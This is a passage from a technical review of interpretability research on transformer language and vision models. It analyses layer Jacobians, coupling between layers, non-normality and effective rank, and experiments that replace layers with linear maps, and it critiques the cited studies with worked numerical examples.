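| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 62.4 |

Depth and width can't explain any of these differences, so a stronger correlation than theirs is easy to achieve. The amount and quality of training are more plausible alternative explanations. Coupling and performance both rise during training, so better training could increase both without either affecting the other.

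The p-value also assumes that the models are independent, although many share a developer, a design or a base model. CodeLlama, for example, is Llama 2 with further training. The width-dependent baseline could also produce part of the correlation if wider models tend to score better. The relationship held when Aubry and colleagues varied the proportion of directions in the score, but K still grew with width.

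They found an even closer relationship (R² = 0.93) in three vision transformers that they trained on CIFAR-10. These models had the same width and depth, which rules out several alternative explanations. But the data points are checkpoints from the three training runs, and both coupling and accuracy rose during training. Almost any quantity that increases steadily during training would correlate with accuracy here.

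Aubry and colleagues also measured coupling after changing only the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. They added "Let's think step by step", a phrase known to help many models with mathematics, to a set of maths problems. Coupling rose in the Llama models, fell in Phi-2 and changed little overall in the Gemma models. They don't report whether the answers improved, but the mixed results give little support to a general link between coupling and good reasoning.

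Researchers could test the causal claim by training copies of one model on the same data and rewarding some of them for higher coupling. If those copies did better than the others on new text at the same training loss, coupling probably helps generalisation.

### What a shared basis would mean

If two layers are strongly coupled, the same input and output directions can describe how both respond to small changes. Nudging a state along one of the top input directions should then change both layers' contributions along the same output direction. This is useful for studying a group of neighbouring layers, but it covers only the top K directions and the inputs tested.

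The formula with USUᵀ assumes that a layer's input directions match its output directions, which coupling doesn't imply. When an input direction and its output direction are the same up to sign, the layer only rescales that direction, which gives the Jacobian a real eigenvalue. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) finds that, in all three models it examines, about 98 percent of the eigenvalues of layers' average Jacobians come in complex pairs. An exact match is therefore possible for at most about 2 percent of directions in those averages, although approximate matches could be more common. If coupled layers share one set of input directions and a different set of output directions, one layer's output directions will not match the next layer's input directions.

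Coupling also wouldn't show that two layers do the same thing, because they could have identical Jacobians but add different constant vectors to every state. Aubry and colleagues suggest that coupling explains why developers can sometimes remove or merge layers with little loss, but similar Jacobians alone wouldn't make that safe.

Finally, the singular basis of the hidden states can change from layer to layer even when coupling is perfect. Suppose every layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, so all the Jacobians are identical. A thin cloud of states along (1, 1) would lie along (2, 1) after one layer and (4, 1) after two, so its main direction would turn from 45° to 27° and then 14° from the first axis. The turning bases that Sarfati and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium are therefore compatible with strong coupling. Even with strong coupling, a rotate-and-stretch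 map would need a separate basis for each layer.

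## What happens when the local maps of many layers are multiplied?

Multiplying the Jacobians of a trained language model's layers gives a map that amplifies small changes along a few directions far more than along the rest. Each Jacobian describes how one layer responds to a small change in its input, so by the chain rule the product

P = J_L ⋯ J₂J₁

describes how the final state responds to a small change in the first one. The singular values of the separate layers don't determine those of P, because the result also depends on whether each layer stretches the directions that the previous layer stretched.

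In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, released in May 2026, Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The Jacobians include the skip connection and were computed at the last-token states of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For OLMo, they repeated the analysis on the random starting weights, which helps separate the effects of training from the effects of the architecture. Most of their results describe each layer's average Jacobian over the passages.

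### Non-normal matrices

A non-normal matrix, whose eigenvectors aren't perpendicular, can stretch vectors much more than its eigenvalues suggest. For example, suppose a layer adds the second coordinate to the first and changes nothing else. Its matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Both eigenvalues are 1, which might suggest that a stack of these layers does little, but the stack stretches some changes more and more:

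| Number of layers | Rows of the product | Singular values | Effective rank | Henrici departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 1.62 and 0.62 | 1.46 | 0.58 |
| 2 | (1, 2) and (0, 1) | 2.41 and 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| 10 | (1, 10) and (0, 1) | 10.10 and 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The eigenvalues are 1 in every row. The effective rank here is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. It is 2 if the two gains are equal and close to 1 if one is much larger. The Henrici departure measures non-normality as

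√(‖J‖² − Σ|λᵢ|²) / ‖J‖

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. It is 0 for a normal matrix and approaches 1 for a strongly non-normal one.

Fernando and Guitchounts also use a score called self-alignment, which measures the overlap between the spaces spanned by a layer's 64 leading input directions and its 64 leading output directions. The score is 1 if the two spaces coincide and, in a model with 4,096 dimensions, about 0.016 if they are unrelated.

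### From early layers to late ones

In Llama, self-alignment rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, while the Henrici departure fell from 0.91 to 0.47. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a change from layers that mostly rotate vectors to layers that are nearly symmetric. A symmetric matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips vectors along perpendicular axes.

Low self-alignment shows that a layer maps changes along the directions it amplifies most to different directions. Calling this "rotation" can mislead. A true rotation is a normal matrix, with a Henrici departure of 0. The ten-layer product in the table has real eigenvalues and therefore no rotation in that sense, but the squared overlap between its leading input and output directions is only 0.04.

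The Jacobians of late layers are nearly symmetric mainly because the skip connection adds an identity matrix, which makes up more of the Jacobian with depth. After Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every layer of Llama. The size of the remainder, relative to the whole Jacobian, fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. They say this test rules out the identity as the explanation, but their measurements support it.

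The averages for each part of the network show what training changes:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 |

Most layers of the untrained OLMo are almost symmetric, probably because their random contributions are small compared with the identity. Training makes OLMo's layers less symmetric at every depth, but the change is smallest near the end.

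A layer's local map can be nearly symmetric and still stretch some directions far more than others. In Llama, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value was about a million in the early layers, 100 to 1,000 in the middle layers and 100,000 to a million in the late layers.

### A few directions dominate the product

The effective rank of Llama's last layer alone was about 436, while the product of all 32 layers had an effective rank of 6.7. The product of Gemma's 42 layers had an effective rank of 5.9. For OLMo, the product's effective rank was 326 before training and about 42 after.

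Fernando and Guitchounts say the effective rank of OLMo's product fell by two orders of magnitude during training, but a fall from 326 to 42 is only about eightfold. They may have compared the trained model's product with the last layer of the untrained model alone, which had an effective rank of 4,006.

The true fall in effective rank is probably larger than eightfold, because Fernando and Guitchounts kept at most 512 singular values when multiplying OLMo's layers. No product could therefore have an effective rank above 512. This limit has little effect on a value of 42, but it could greatly reduce the value for an untrained network whose gains are nearly equal. The same limit seems to apply to the figure of 436 for Llama's last layer.

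They interpret the result for Llama to mean that only about seven input directions survive to the output, which would limit how many independent features the network can carry. This doesn't follow, because effective rank measures how unequal the gains are. A map that multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 1 has an effective rank of 1.06, but it still passes on changes along the second direction at full size. The Jacobians also describe the effects of tiny changes, whereas replacing a word makes a large change. The figure of seven doesn't conflict with the roughly 256 directions that mattered for GPT-2's output, since that test removed parts of the hidden states and then ran the real layers.

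### Removing the non-normal part

To find out whether non-normality causes the collapse, Fernando and Guitchounts used the Schur decomposition, which writes any square matrix as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

Q is unitary (the complex counterpart of a rotation or reflection), and Q* is its inverse. Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. The matrix is normal exactly when N is zero. In the toy example, Q and Λ are the identity and N contains the single off-diagonal 1. Removing N leaves the identity, and the product of any number of identity layers has an effective rank of 2.

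They multiplied N by a factor c in every layer and then recomputed the product:

| Model | N removed (c = 0) | N unchanged (c = 1) | N doubled (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The middle column differs slightly from the earlier figures for Llama and OLMo, perhaps because the two calculations dropped small singular values differently. In the untrained OLMo, changing c made little difference.

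Removing N therefore raised the effective rank about sixfold in each trained model, but much of the collapse remains in Llama and Gemma even when every layer is normal. Llama's effective rank of 45.4, for example, is only about 1 percent of its 4,096 dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts's claim that removing N largely dissolves the bottleneck is too strong for these two models.

The result may also depend on the order of the eigenvalues along the diagonal of Λ. The method allows any order, but different orders generally give different matrices once N is removed. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), one order gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the other gives a matrix whose entries are all 0.5. Repeating the experiment with several orders would show how much the order affects the result.

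The first control replaced N with a random matrix of the same size, which raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. The collapse therefore depends on the learned structure of N, not just its size. Fernando and Guitchounts say this control preserves the eigenvalues, but a random matrix also has entries below the diagonal, which change them, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of N's structure as well as they suggest.

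The second control replaced each layer's Q with a random one and kept Λ and N. This leaves every layer's singular values unchanged and alters only how the directions of different layers line up. The effective rank rose from 7.1 to 16.5 in Llama and from 55.5 to 305 in OLMo, so in OLMo the collapse depends heavily on how the trained layers line up.

### Do neighbouring layers line up?

That result is surprising because neighbouring layers hardly matched in another measurement. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. The average overlap was 0.016 in Llama, the same as chance, and 0.032 in the trained OLMo. Without the skip connection, it was 0.019 in Llama and 0.060 in OLMo, with values of 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14 of OLMo.

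They conclude that layers are at most weakly coordinated. The random-Q control suggests this test misses some of the coordination in OLMo. For example, the layers could line up along directions outside the leading 64, or many small overlaps could add up over 32 layers.

The near-chance overlap is also compatible with the block coupling that Aubry and colleagues found. Coupled layers have the same input directions and the same output directions, but the output directions of one layer needn't match the input directions of the next. For example, two layers that both read the first coordinate and add it to the second are perfectly coupled, but the overlap between the first layer's output direction and the second layer's input direction is zero.

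The two studies also use different matrices. Aubry and colleagues left out the skip connection and computed Jacobians for individual prompts, with all the other tokens present. In an additional test, they compared output directions with input directions, which is closer to the measurement in Llama and OLMo. A strong match in that test would be harder to reconcile with the near-chance result for Llama without its skip connection, though the different contexts and the averaging could still explain the discrepancy.

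Another way to look for alignment is to compare how much the whole stack stretches its input with how much each layer does. The largest singular value of a product can't exceed the product of the layers' largest singular values, and it reaches that limit only if the most-stretched directions line up. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a coherence score of this kind for Pythia models. A score below 1 indicates imperfect alignment. The average stretching per layer settled early in training, but the stretching of individual layers kept changing.

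### Rotation and complex eigenvalues

Fernando and Guitchounts argue that earlier studies missed rotation because they used singular values instead of eigenvalues. Singular values alone do miss rotation, since they are the same for a 90° rotation as for the identity.

The full SVD doesn't lose this information. From J = UΣVᵀ it follows that

UᵀJU = ΣVᵀU

and the matrix on the right has the same eigenvalues as J. The factor VᵀU describes how the output directions are turned relative to the input directions. Self-alignment, which Fernando and Guitchounts use as evidence of rotation, comes from this same factor.

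Their main evidence for rotation is that about 98 percent of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, in every model and at every layer. But almost any large matrix without special structure has mostly complex eigenvalues. According to a theorem by Edelman, Kostlan and Shub, described in *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016), a d × d matrix of independent, normally distributed real numbers has on average about

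√(2d/π)

real eigenvalues when d is large. For d = 4,096, that is about 51, so 98.8 percent of the eigenvalues are complex. If exactly 98 percent of a Llama layer's eigenvalues were complex, it would have about 82 real ones, slightly more than the random matrix.

The skip connection doesn't affect this comparison. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) point out in *Chaos in reason* that adding the identity to a matrix raises every eigenvalue by 1. This shift doesn't change whether an eigenvalue is real or complex. The singular values change in a more complicated way.

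The 98 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that training creates rotation. The angles of the eigenvalues are more informative, because 1 + 0.01i and 0.5 + 0.5i both count as complex, but the first turns vectors by about 0.6° per layer and the second by 45°. In the untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues beyond the first layer cluster tightly around 1, so their angles are small. After training they spread out widely, which is better evidence of learned rotation.

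### Average Jacobians

A Jacobian averaged over texts may not resemble the Jacobian for any one of them. Suppose that two consecutive layers each double the first coordinate and erase the second for text A, but erase the first and double the second for text B. The product of the two layers' Jacobians has an effective rank of 1 for either text. But averaging the Jacobians over the two texts gives the identity at each layer, so the product of the averages has an effective rank of 2.

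Averaging can also make the effective rank too low. If both layers double the first coordinate for every text, but multiply the second by 2 for text A and by −2 for text B, the product for each text has an effective rank of 2. Averaging each layer's Jacobian over the two texts cancels the second coordinate, so the product of the averages has rank 1. Fernando and Guitchounts used average Jacobians for the Schur experiment and apparently for the other products too, so we can't tell from their figures how strongly the layers narrow the response to one text.

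In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they computed 768 exact Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, using prompts that ranged from recipes to code. The average Jacobian differed visibly from the individual ones in both singular values and singular directions.

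Ostrow and colleagues also work out which directions remain strong after averaging. The averaged map's gain along a direction equals the typical size of the response multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1. One measures how similar the response is across later tokens, and the other measures how similar it is across contexts. A direction with large but inconsistent effects can therefore disappear from the averaged map. They also prove that the directions with the largest averaged gains can account for almost all or almost none of the hidden states' variance.

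Averaging can also be useful for ignoring effects specific to one prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, averages many-layer Jacobians over 1,000 prompts to find which words a hidden state tends to make a model produce. The loss of directions that are inconsistent across prompts is intentional.

### A context of one token

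The Jacobians in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* also leave out most of what attention does. Fernando and Guitchounts took each last-token state from a full passage but passed it through every layer as if it were the only token in the text. The derivatives are exact for this artificial single-token case.

Jaca and colleagues split attention's response to a small change into two parts. In the first, the attention weights stay fixed and the changed information passes through them. In the second, the change alters the weights, so attention takes information from different tokens. With only one token, the weight is always 1, so the second part is zero. The first part is also too large. If a token's weight on itself is 0.1 in a real passage, treating it as the only token makes the first part ten times as large.

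In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Jaca and colleagues found that attention was spread over several tokens rather than fixed on one, so the attention weights can still change with the input.

They also tested small changes in the complete network. A disturbance to one token's starting state grew in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank near the end. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial disturbance (the fitted exponent was 0.993, where 1 is perfect proportionality). This supports using multiplied Jacobians for small changes, provided that the Jacobians come from the real context.

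### Freezing the non-linear factors

A Jacobian predicts how the output will change, but multiplying it by the input doesn't generally give the output itself. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, modified the calculation so that it does. The method relies on the fact that each non-linear step in many current models multiplies a vector by factors that themselves depend on the input:

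- **Normalisation** divides a vector by a measure of its size. Golden treats that size as a constant.
- **Attention** takes a weighted sum of vectors from different tokens. Golden treats the weights as constants.
- **Feed-forward networks** often use the Swish function, which multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1. Golden treats this factor as a constant.

With these factors frozen at their values for one prompt, and with no constant offsets in the layers, every remaining step is linear. The derivatives of the frozen network form the detached Jacobian, which has one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's starting vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's output:

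y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + … + Jₖ⁺xₖ

In Golden's first tests, rounding caused a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. This error was below 10⁻¹³ in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version that used 64-bit numbers.

The ordinary Jacobian fails at this partly because the output of normalisation doesn't depend on the vector's length, so the Jacobian of that step maps the vector itself to zero. If the length is treated as a constant, normalisation only divides by that constant, and multiplying the vector by the resulting Jacobian gives the correct result.

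### Exact at one input

The frozen map reproduces the output for its own prompt, but it doesn't predict the output for other inputs. The Swish function, x · sigmoid(x), illustrates this for a single number. At x = 2, the sigmoid factor is 0.881, so the frozen map multiplies every input by 0.881. The ordinary derivative at x = 2 is 1.091. It gives a second prediction if we start from the known output and add 1.091 times the change in x:

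| Input | True output | Frozen map | Known output plus derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 2.642 | 2.852 |

The frozen map is exact at an input of 2 but wrong at 2.1, because the true factor changes with the input. The derivative accounts for that change, so it predicts nearby outputs better. Golden notes the same limitation and recomputes the matrices for every prompt.

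Exact reproduction at one input is also weak evidence that a model is close to linear. For any non-zero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² sends x exactly to y. Golden's matrices are more meaningful because they follow the model's computation, but other choices are possible. In Llama's feed-forward networks, the Swish output multiplies a second vector that is linear in the input. Golden freezes the Swish output and lets the second vector vary. Freezing the second vector and the sigmoid factor within Swish instead would give the same output with a different matrix, and so different singular vectors.

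### Turning singular vectors into words

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* translates the singular vectors of the detached Jacobian into the closest words in a model's vocabulary. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions correspond to possible next words, such as "most" and "first". The input directions correspond to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to some words with no clear connection to the prompt.

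Golden decomposed the map from the input to each layer of Qwen 3 14B, which continues the same prompt with "only". From about layer 25, the leading directions gave words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and "only" became prominent in later layers. Golden interprets this as the model building up concepts related to the prompt before arriving at its prediction.

Some of this pattern follows from the method. In 100 short phrases, the matrices for the first token had an average stable rank, Σσᵢ²/σ₁², of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. One singular value therefore accounts for nearly all of such a matrix. Unless the token's starting vector is almost perpendicular to the leading input direction, its contribution to the output must point nearly along the leading output direction. If that token contributes much of the output, the direction will translate into the words the model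 is about to predict. The related words in the second and third directions, such as "coast" and "deck", are more informative because the prediction doesn't require them.

Golden also applied one prompt's frozen map to another prompt. He computed the map for "The Golden Gate" up to a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B, multiplied it by the starting vectors of "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into the second prompt's state at that layer. The model then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, whereas without the intervention it described two people standing beside a building. This pilot had only one example for each of three models, but it fits the idea that the frozen factors contain much of the information about their own prompt.

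## Does the model still work when a layer is replaced by its linear map?

A language model can still work when a linear map replaces a quarter of its layers, but it is noticeably less accurate. Using the map usually works better than deleting the same layers, though not for every model or every choice of data used to fit the map. Researchers test this by replacing one or more layers with the map, running the rest of the network as usual and measuring the output.

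### Small errors with large effects

The error in the hidden state doesn't determine the damage to the output, because later layers depend on some directions much more than others. Suppose that the true state after a layer is (10, 0.5). The rest of the network ignores the first coordinate and uses the second, y, to answer "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4y)). Two maps predict this state:

| | State | Error, relative to the state's length | Probability of "yes" |
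|---|---|---|---|
| True state | (10, 0.5) | | 88% |
| Map A | (8, 0.5) | 20% | 88% |
| Map B | (10, −0.5) | 10% | 12% |

Least squares would favour map B, which has half the error of map A, even though map B reverses the answer and map A leaves the output unchanged. This effect can be large in practice. In Salfati's experiment on GPT-2, removing the narrow directions raised the perplexity enormously even though they held little of the variance.

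### Deletion as the baseline

Deleting a layer passes its input straight to the next layer, which is the same as replacing the layer with the identity baseline in the running network. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (Zhang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including those by Gromov and colleagues and Men and colleagues, that find removable layers in the middle-to-late part of language models. If a model hardly needs a layer, replacing the layer with a linear map will also do little harm, even if the map captures nothing about what the layer does.

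A linear map therefore has to beat deletion. One way to measure this is the share of the lost score that the map recovers:

(score with map − score with deletion) / (original score − score with deletion)

This is 0 if the map does no better than deletion and 1 if it restores the original score.

### Shortcuts to the last layer

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) used linear maps to skip all of a model's remaining layers. They fitted a least-squares map for every pair of layers in GPT-2 and BERT without retraining either model, using one randomly chosen token from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. On 3,000 other sentences, they mapped a state directly to the last layer and checked whether the most probable token matched the full model's choice.

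In the 48-layer GPT-2, the maps from early layers matched the full model's prediction 28 to 45 percent of the time. When the remaining layers were deleted instead of replaced by a map, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points lower at every starting layer up to layer 44. Some of the early matches probably come from common word pairs, because an early state contains little information beyond the current token.

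The advantage over deletion is smaller when the output has to stay close to the original. Yom Din and colleagues let the 24-layer versions of both models stop early whenever one token was clearly more probable than the rest. At 95 percent agreement with the full model, the linear maps saved an average of 3.3 layers in GPT-2, compared with 1.4 for deletion alone, and 4.8 in BERT, compared with 3.5.

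Another experiment replaced only the attention part of each remaining layer with a linear map that acts on one token at a time. In GPT-2, this did less harm than replacing the feed-forward networks or the normalisation, which is surprising because attention is the only part that brings in information from other tokens. However, the experiment used single sentences, which contain much less context than full documents.

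Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the layers with the highest linearity scores one after another. In a second version, they replaced these layers with linear maps and trained the maps on a collection of simple stories to reproduce the original hidden states. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose less than with plain removal. The second version added both linear maps and extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fitted maps contributed by themselves.

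### Replacing eight layers of Llama 3

In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison. They removed eight consecutive layers from the 32-layer Llama 3 8B Instruct, choosing the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions. Then they adjusted the last layer before the gap to make up for the missing ones.

Let m be the output of that layer's feed-forward network and y the residual stream just before m is added. The layer normally outputs y + m. ReplaceMe changes this to y + Tm, choosing the matrix T to bring the result as close as possible to the state after the removed layers. Setting T to the identity is the same as simply deleting those layers. Because the feed-forward network ends with a matrix multiplication, T can be merged into its weights without adding parameters.

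They fitted T on 8,000 samples of instruction data and did not retrain the model. The table shows the perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and the average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks relative to the original model:

| Matrix T | Perplexity | Relative accuracy | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no layers removed | 3.1 | 100% | |
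| Identity (deletion) | 2,217 | 82.5% | 0% |
| Rotation or reflection only | 701 | 85.7% | 18% |
| Diagonal (rescales each coordinate) | 89 | 88.4% | 34% |
| Any matrix, least squares | 21 | 89.6% | 41% |
| Any matrix, best match in direction | 16 | 90.9% | 48% |

Replacing a layer with a linear map preserves more accuracy than deleting it, but even the best map recovers only about half of the accuracy that deletion loses. The relative accuracies are also inflated, because guessing would score about 37.5 percent on these benchmarks. The original model scores 69.7 percent and the model with the best map scores 63.4 percent, so it keeps about 80 percent of the original's advantage over guessing.

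Deleting layers worsens perplexity severely, even when the drop in multiple-choice accuracy is tolerable. Multiple-choice questions only require the model to rank a few given answers, while perplexity depends on the probability it assigns to the correct word among the whole vocabulary. Reporting only accuracy would therefore greatly understate what the deleted layers contribute.

Larger models seem to tolerate replacement better. With a quarter of their layers replaced, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 kept 88 percent of its accuracy and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 kept 97 percent. But Shopkhoev and colleagues don't report these two models' accuracy when the layers are deleted without a replacement, so the larger model may just have more layers it can do without.

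### The choice of fitting data

Whether a map beats deletion can depend on the text used to fit it. When Shopkhoev and colleagues fitted the least-squares map on ordinary web pages instead of instruction data, the relative accuracy fell from 89.6 to 80.5 percent, below the 82.5 percent for deletion. The perplexity was still 27, far better than deletion's. For a model trained to follow instructions, the states that web pages produce are probably unrepresentative of those that benchmark questions produce.

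The linear map works better when it is fitted on the task being tested. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original model scored 93 percent, and deleting the layers lowered this to 68.7 percent. Replacing them with a least-squares map fitted on general instructions gave 85.8 percent, and fitting the map on SciQ's own training questions gave 89 percent. A single matrix can therefore approximate the removed layers better on one kind of text than on text in general.

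Yom Din and colleagues found that the maps depended less on the fitting data. When they fitted maps on news sentences and tested them on Wikipedia, or the reverse, agreement with the full model fell by 5.5 to 8 percent in GPT-2 and hardly changed in BERT. Both sources are edited prose, so they differ less than web pages and instructions do.

### What retraining changes

In the comparison on Llama 3, the linear map fitted to match only the direction of the states preserved the output better than the least-squares map, giving a lower perplexity even though least squares has the smallest squared error by definition. One likely reason is that normalisation removes the length of a state before later layers use it, so errors in length often matter less than errors in direction.

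Shopkhoev and colleagues show the same thing more strongly with Llama 2 7B. Replacing a quarter of its layers raised the perplexity from 3.4 to 22.4. Training only the matrix T on web text then lowered it to 5.4, and training the whole remaining model lowered it to 4.9. Much of the initial increase therefore came from how they had fitted the map rather than from requiring it to be linear.

Retraining also makes the result harder to interpret, because a trained map may compensate for the missing layers without reproducing what they compute. The problem is worse when the rest of the network can change. Balogh, for example, replaced 12 of GPT-2 medium's feed-forward networks with fixed linear maps, one at a time, and updated the remaining layers 50 times after each replacement. A good score here shows that the network can adapt to the maps, but not that the maps reproduce the original computation.

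Retraining also helps when layers are deleted. Llama 2 7B kept 90.3 percent of its accuracy with a quarter of its layers deleted and some retraining. Without retraining, the least-squares map kept 89.9 percent and the map fitted to match directions kept 92.5 percent. The linear maps take less compute because they need no retraining, but these scores give little reason to think they preserve much that retraining can't recover after deletion.

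### Image models

Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024), in *TOAST*, ran the comparison with deletion on vision transformers, fitting each linear map on only 500 training images. These are the results for a small model called DeiT-S on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark:

| Layers replaced | Original accuracy | Deletion | Linear map | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
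| Last layer | 73.85% | 73.61% | 73.78% | 71% |
| Last two layers | 73.85% | 68.41% | 70.01% | 29% |

The model works almost as well without its last layer, so the near-perfect score of that layer's linear replacement is little evidence of how linear the layer is. Removing two layers hurts performance more, and replacing them with the linear map recovers a smaller share of what was lost.

Which layers are easy to replace depends on the model. Replacing DeiT-S's first layer lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, while the largest drop in the small DINOv2 model was 17 points, from replacing a layer near the end. For a given model, the pattern was similar across different sets of images.

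Zhang and colleagues studied three models that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs. They deleted every possible run of consecutive layers, 3,018 in all, and found that deleting long runs of early layers did little damage, unlike in the language models of earlier studies. They also compared several ways of fitting linear maps on 100 scenes. Least-squares maps substantially reduced the damage from deletion, but ReplaceMe's direction-matching version often did no better than deletion alone. This may be because it ignores the length of the correction Tm, which matters once the correction is added to the rest of the stream.

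Their best results came from fitting separate maps for different kinds of token. Two of the models have many tokens for image patches and a few special tokens that carry information about the camera or the whole image. Replacing 18 of VGGT-Ω's 48 layers raised the average error in camera position from 0.31 to 0.33 metres. ReplaceMe had an error of 0.96 metres with the same number of layers removed, though the two methods may also have removed different layers.

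Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, argue that linear maps are the wrong kind of replacement because they can't move information between tokens. They instead replaced each group of similar layers with a single trained transformer layer. Halving the depth of DINOv2 this way lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 84.6 to 84.2 percent, but its segmentation score fell from 47.3 to 42.9. They didn't test linear maps, so they didn't measure how much attention in the replacement layers helps.

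*Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* (Aswani, Jabari and Shafique, 2024) uses DMD to replace a non-linear layer in a simple trained network with a linear operator. Kayal and Dashti cite a follow-up by Aswani and Jabari, *Dynamic mode decomposition along depth in vision transformers* (2026), which applies the method to image transformers. A DMD map that replaces several layers applies the same matrix once per layer, so it should be compared both with deleting those layers and with a single least-squares map fitted from their input to their output. If the single map does much better, the layers may be close to linear as a group without all following the same linear map.

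### The rotate-and-stretch map

None of these studies put the rotate-and-stretch map itself into a running model. The closest evidence comes from Shopkhoev and colleagues, who restricted T to a rotation or a diagonal matrix and conclude that scaling matters much more than rotation for recovering performance.

That conclusion doesn't apply to the rotate-and-stretch map. ReplaceMe uses T only on the output of one feed-forward network and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. Rotating that output is very different from rotating the whole hidden state. The diagonal matrix also rescales the network's own coordinates, whereas the rotate-and-stretch map rescales the main directions of the cloud.

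Sarfati and colleagues built the map from last-token states only. A direct test would need a map that handles every token in the prompt, because later attention layers use all of them. If the singular basis is computed from all tokens, the first token's long vector could dominate it. Given what Zhang and colleagues found for special tokens, it would be sensible to start with separate bases for the first token and the rest.

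The test should then compare the map with deleting the layer, and with the average-step and least-squares baselines proposed earlier for predicting hidden states. The map could easily do worse than deletion if it pairs many weak directions wrongly, because deletion at least leaves each state unchanged.

### Average work and rare inputs

A least-squares map does best on the inputs that contribute most to the total error, which are usually the common ones. Zhang and colleagues derive the cost of using one map for two groups of tokens. In the simplest case, the states are single numbers with the same mean square s in both groups, and a layer multiplies one group by a and the other by b. If the second group makes up a fraction π of the tokens, the best shared multiplier has an average squared error of

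π(1 − π)(a − b)²s

For a given difference between the groups, this error shrinks almost in proportion to π as the second group gets rarer.

For example, suppose that a layer multiplies 99 percent of states by 1.1 and the other 1 percent by 3. The best single multiplier is 1.119, and it explains 97 percent of the later states' total squared length. Its errors for the two groups are very different:

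| | Error with deletion | Error with the best multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Common tokens | 9% | 2% |
| Rare tokens | 67% | 63% |

The linear map corrects most of the error that deleting the layer causes on common tokens, but almost none of the error on rare ones. If the rare tokens are names, numbers or negations that an answer depends on, the model could fail on them while its average score hardly changes.

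Some evidence suggests that real layers behave this way. Razzhigaev and colleagues found a few tokens with very large linear errors in OPT-1.3B. Yom Din and colleagues suggest that attention in GPT-2's late layers may matter only in "more delicate cases", which would explain why replacing it did so little harm on average.

Replacing layers may harm a model's performance more on data from a new source than on data from the source used for training. Tomar and colleagues tested a method called NOSE, which replaces some layers of an image model with feed-forward networks that can't mix tokens. On prostate-cancer slides from the collection used for training, the grading score fell from 93.8 to 85.4. On slides from a separate collection, it fell from 69.1 to 42.6. The difference was much smaller with a second method of combining the image features, where the scores fell by 4.6 and 6.9 points, so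 the size of the effect depends on the rest of the system.

Researchers could look for such failures by comparing the original and modified models' next-token probabilities at every position and reporting the largest changes as well as the average. Repeating the comparison with the layers deleted instead of replaced would show whether the map helps on the inputs where those layers matter most.
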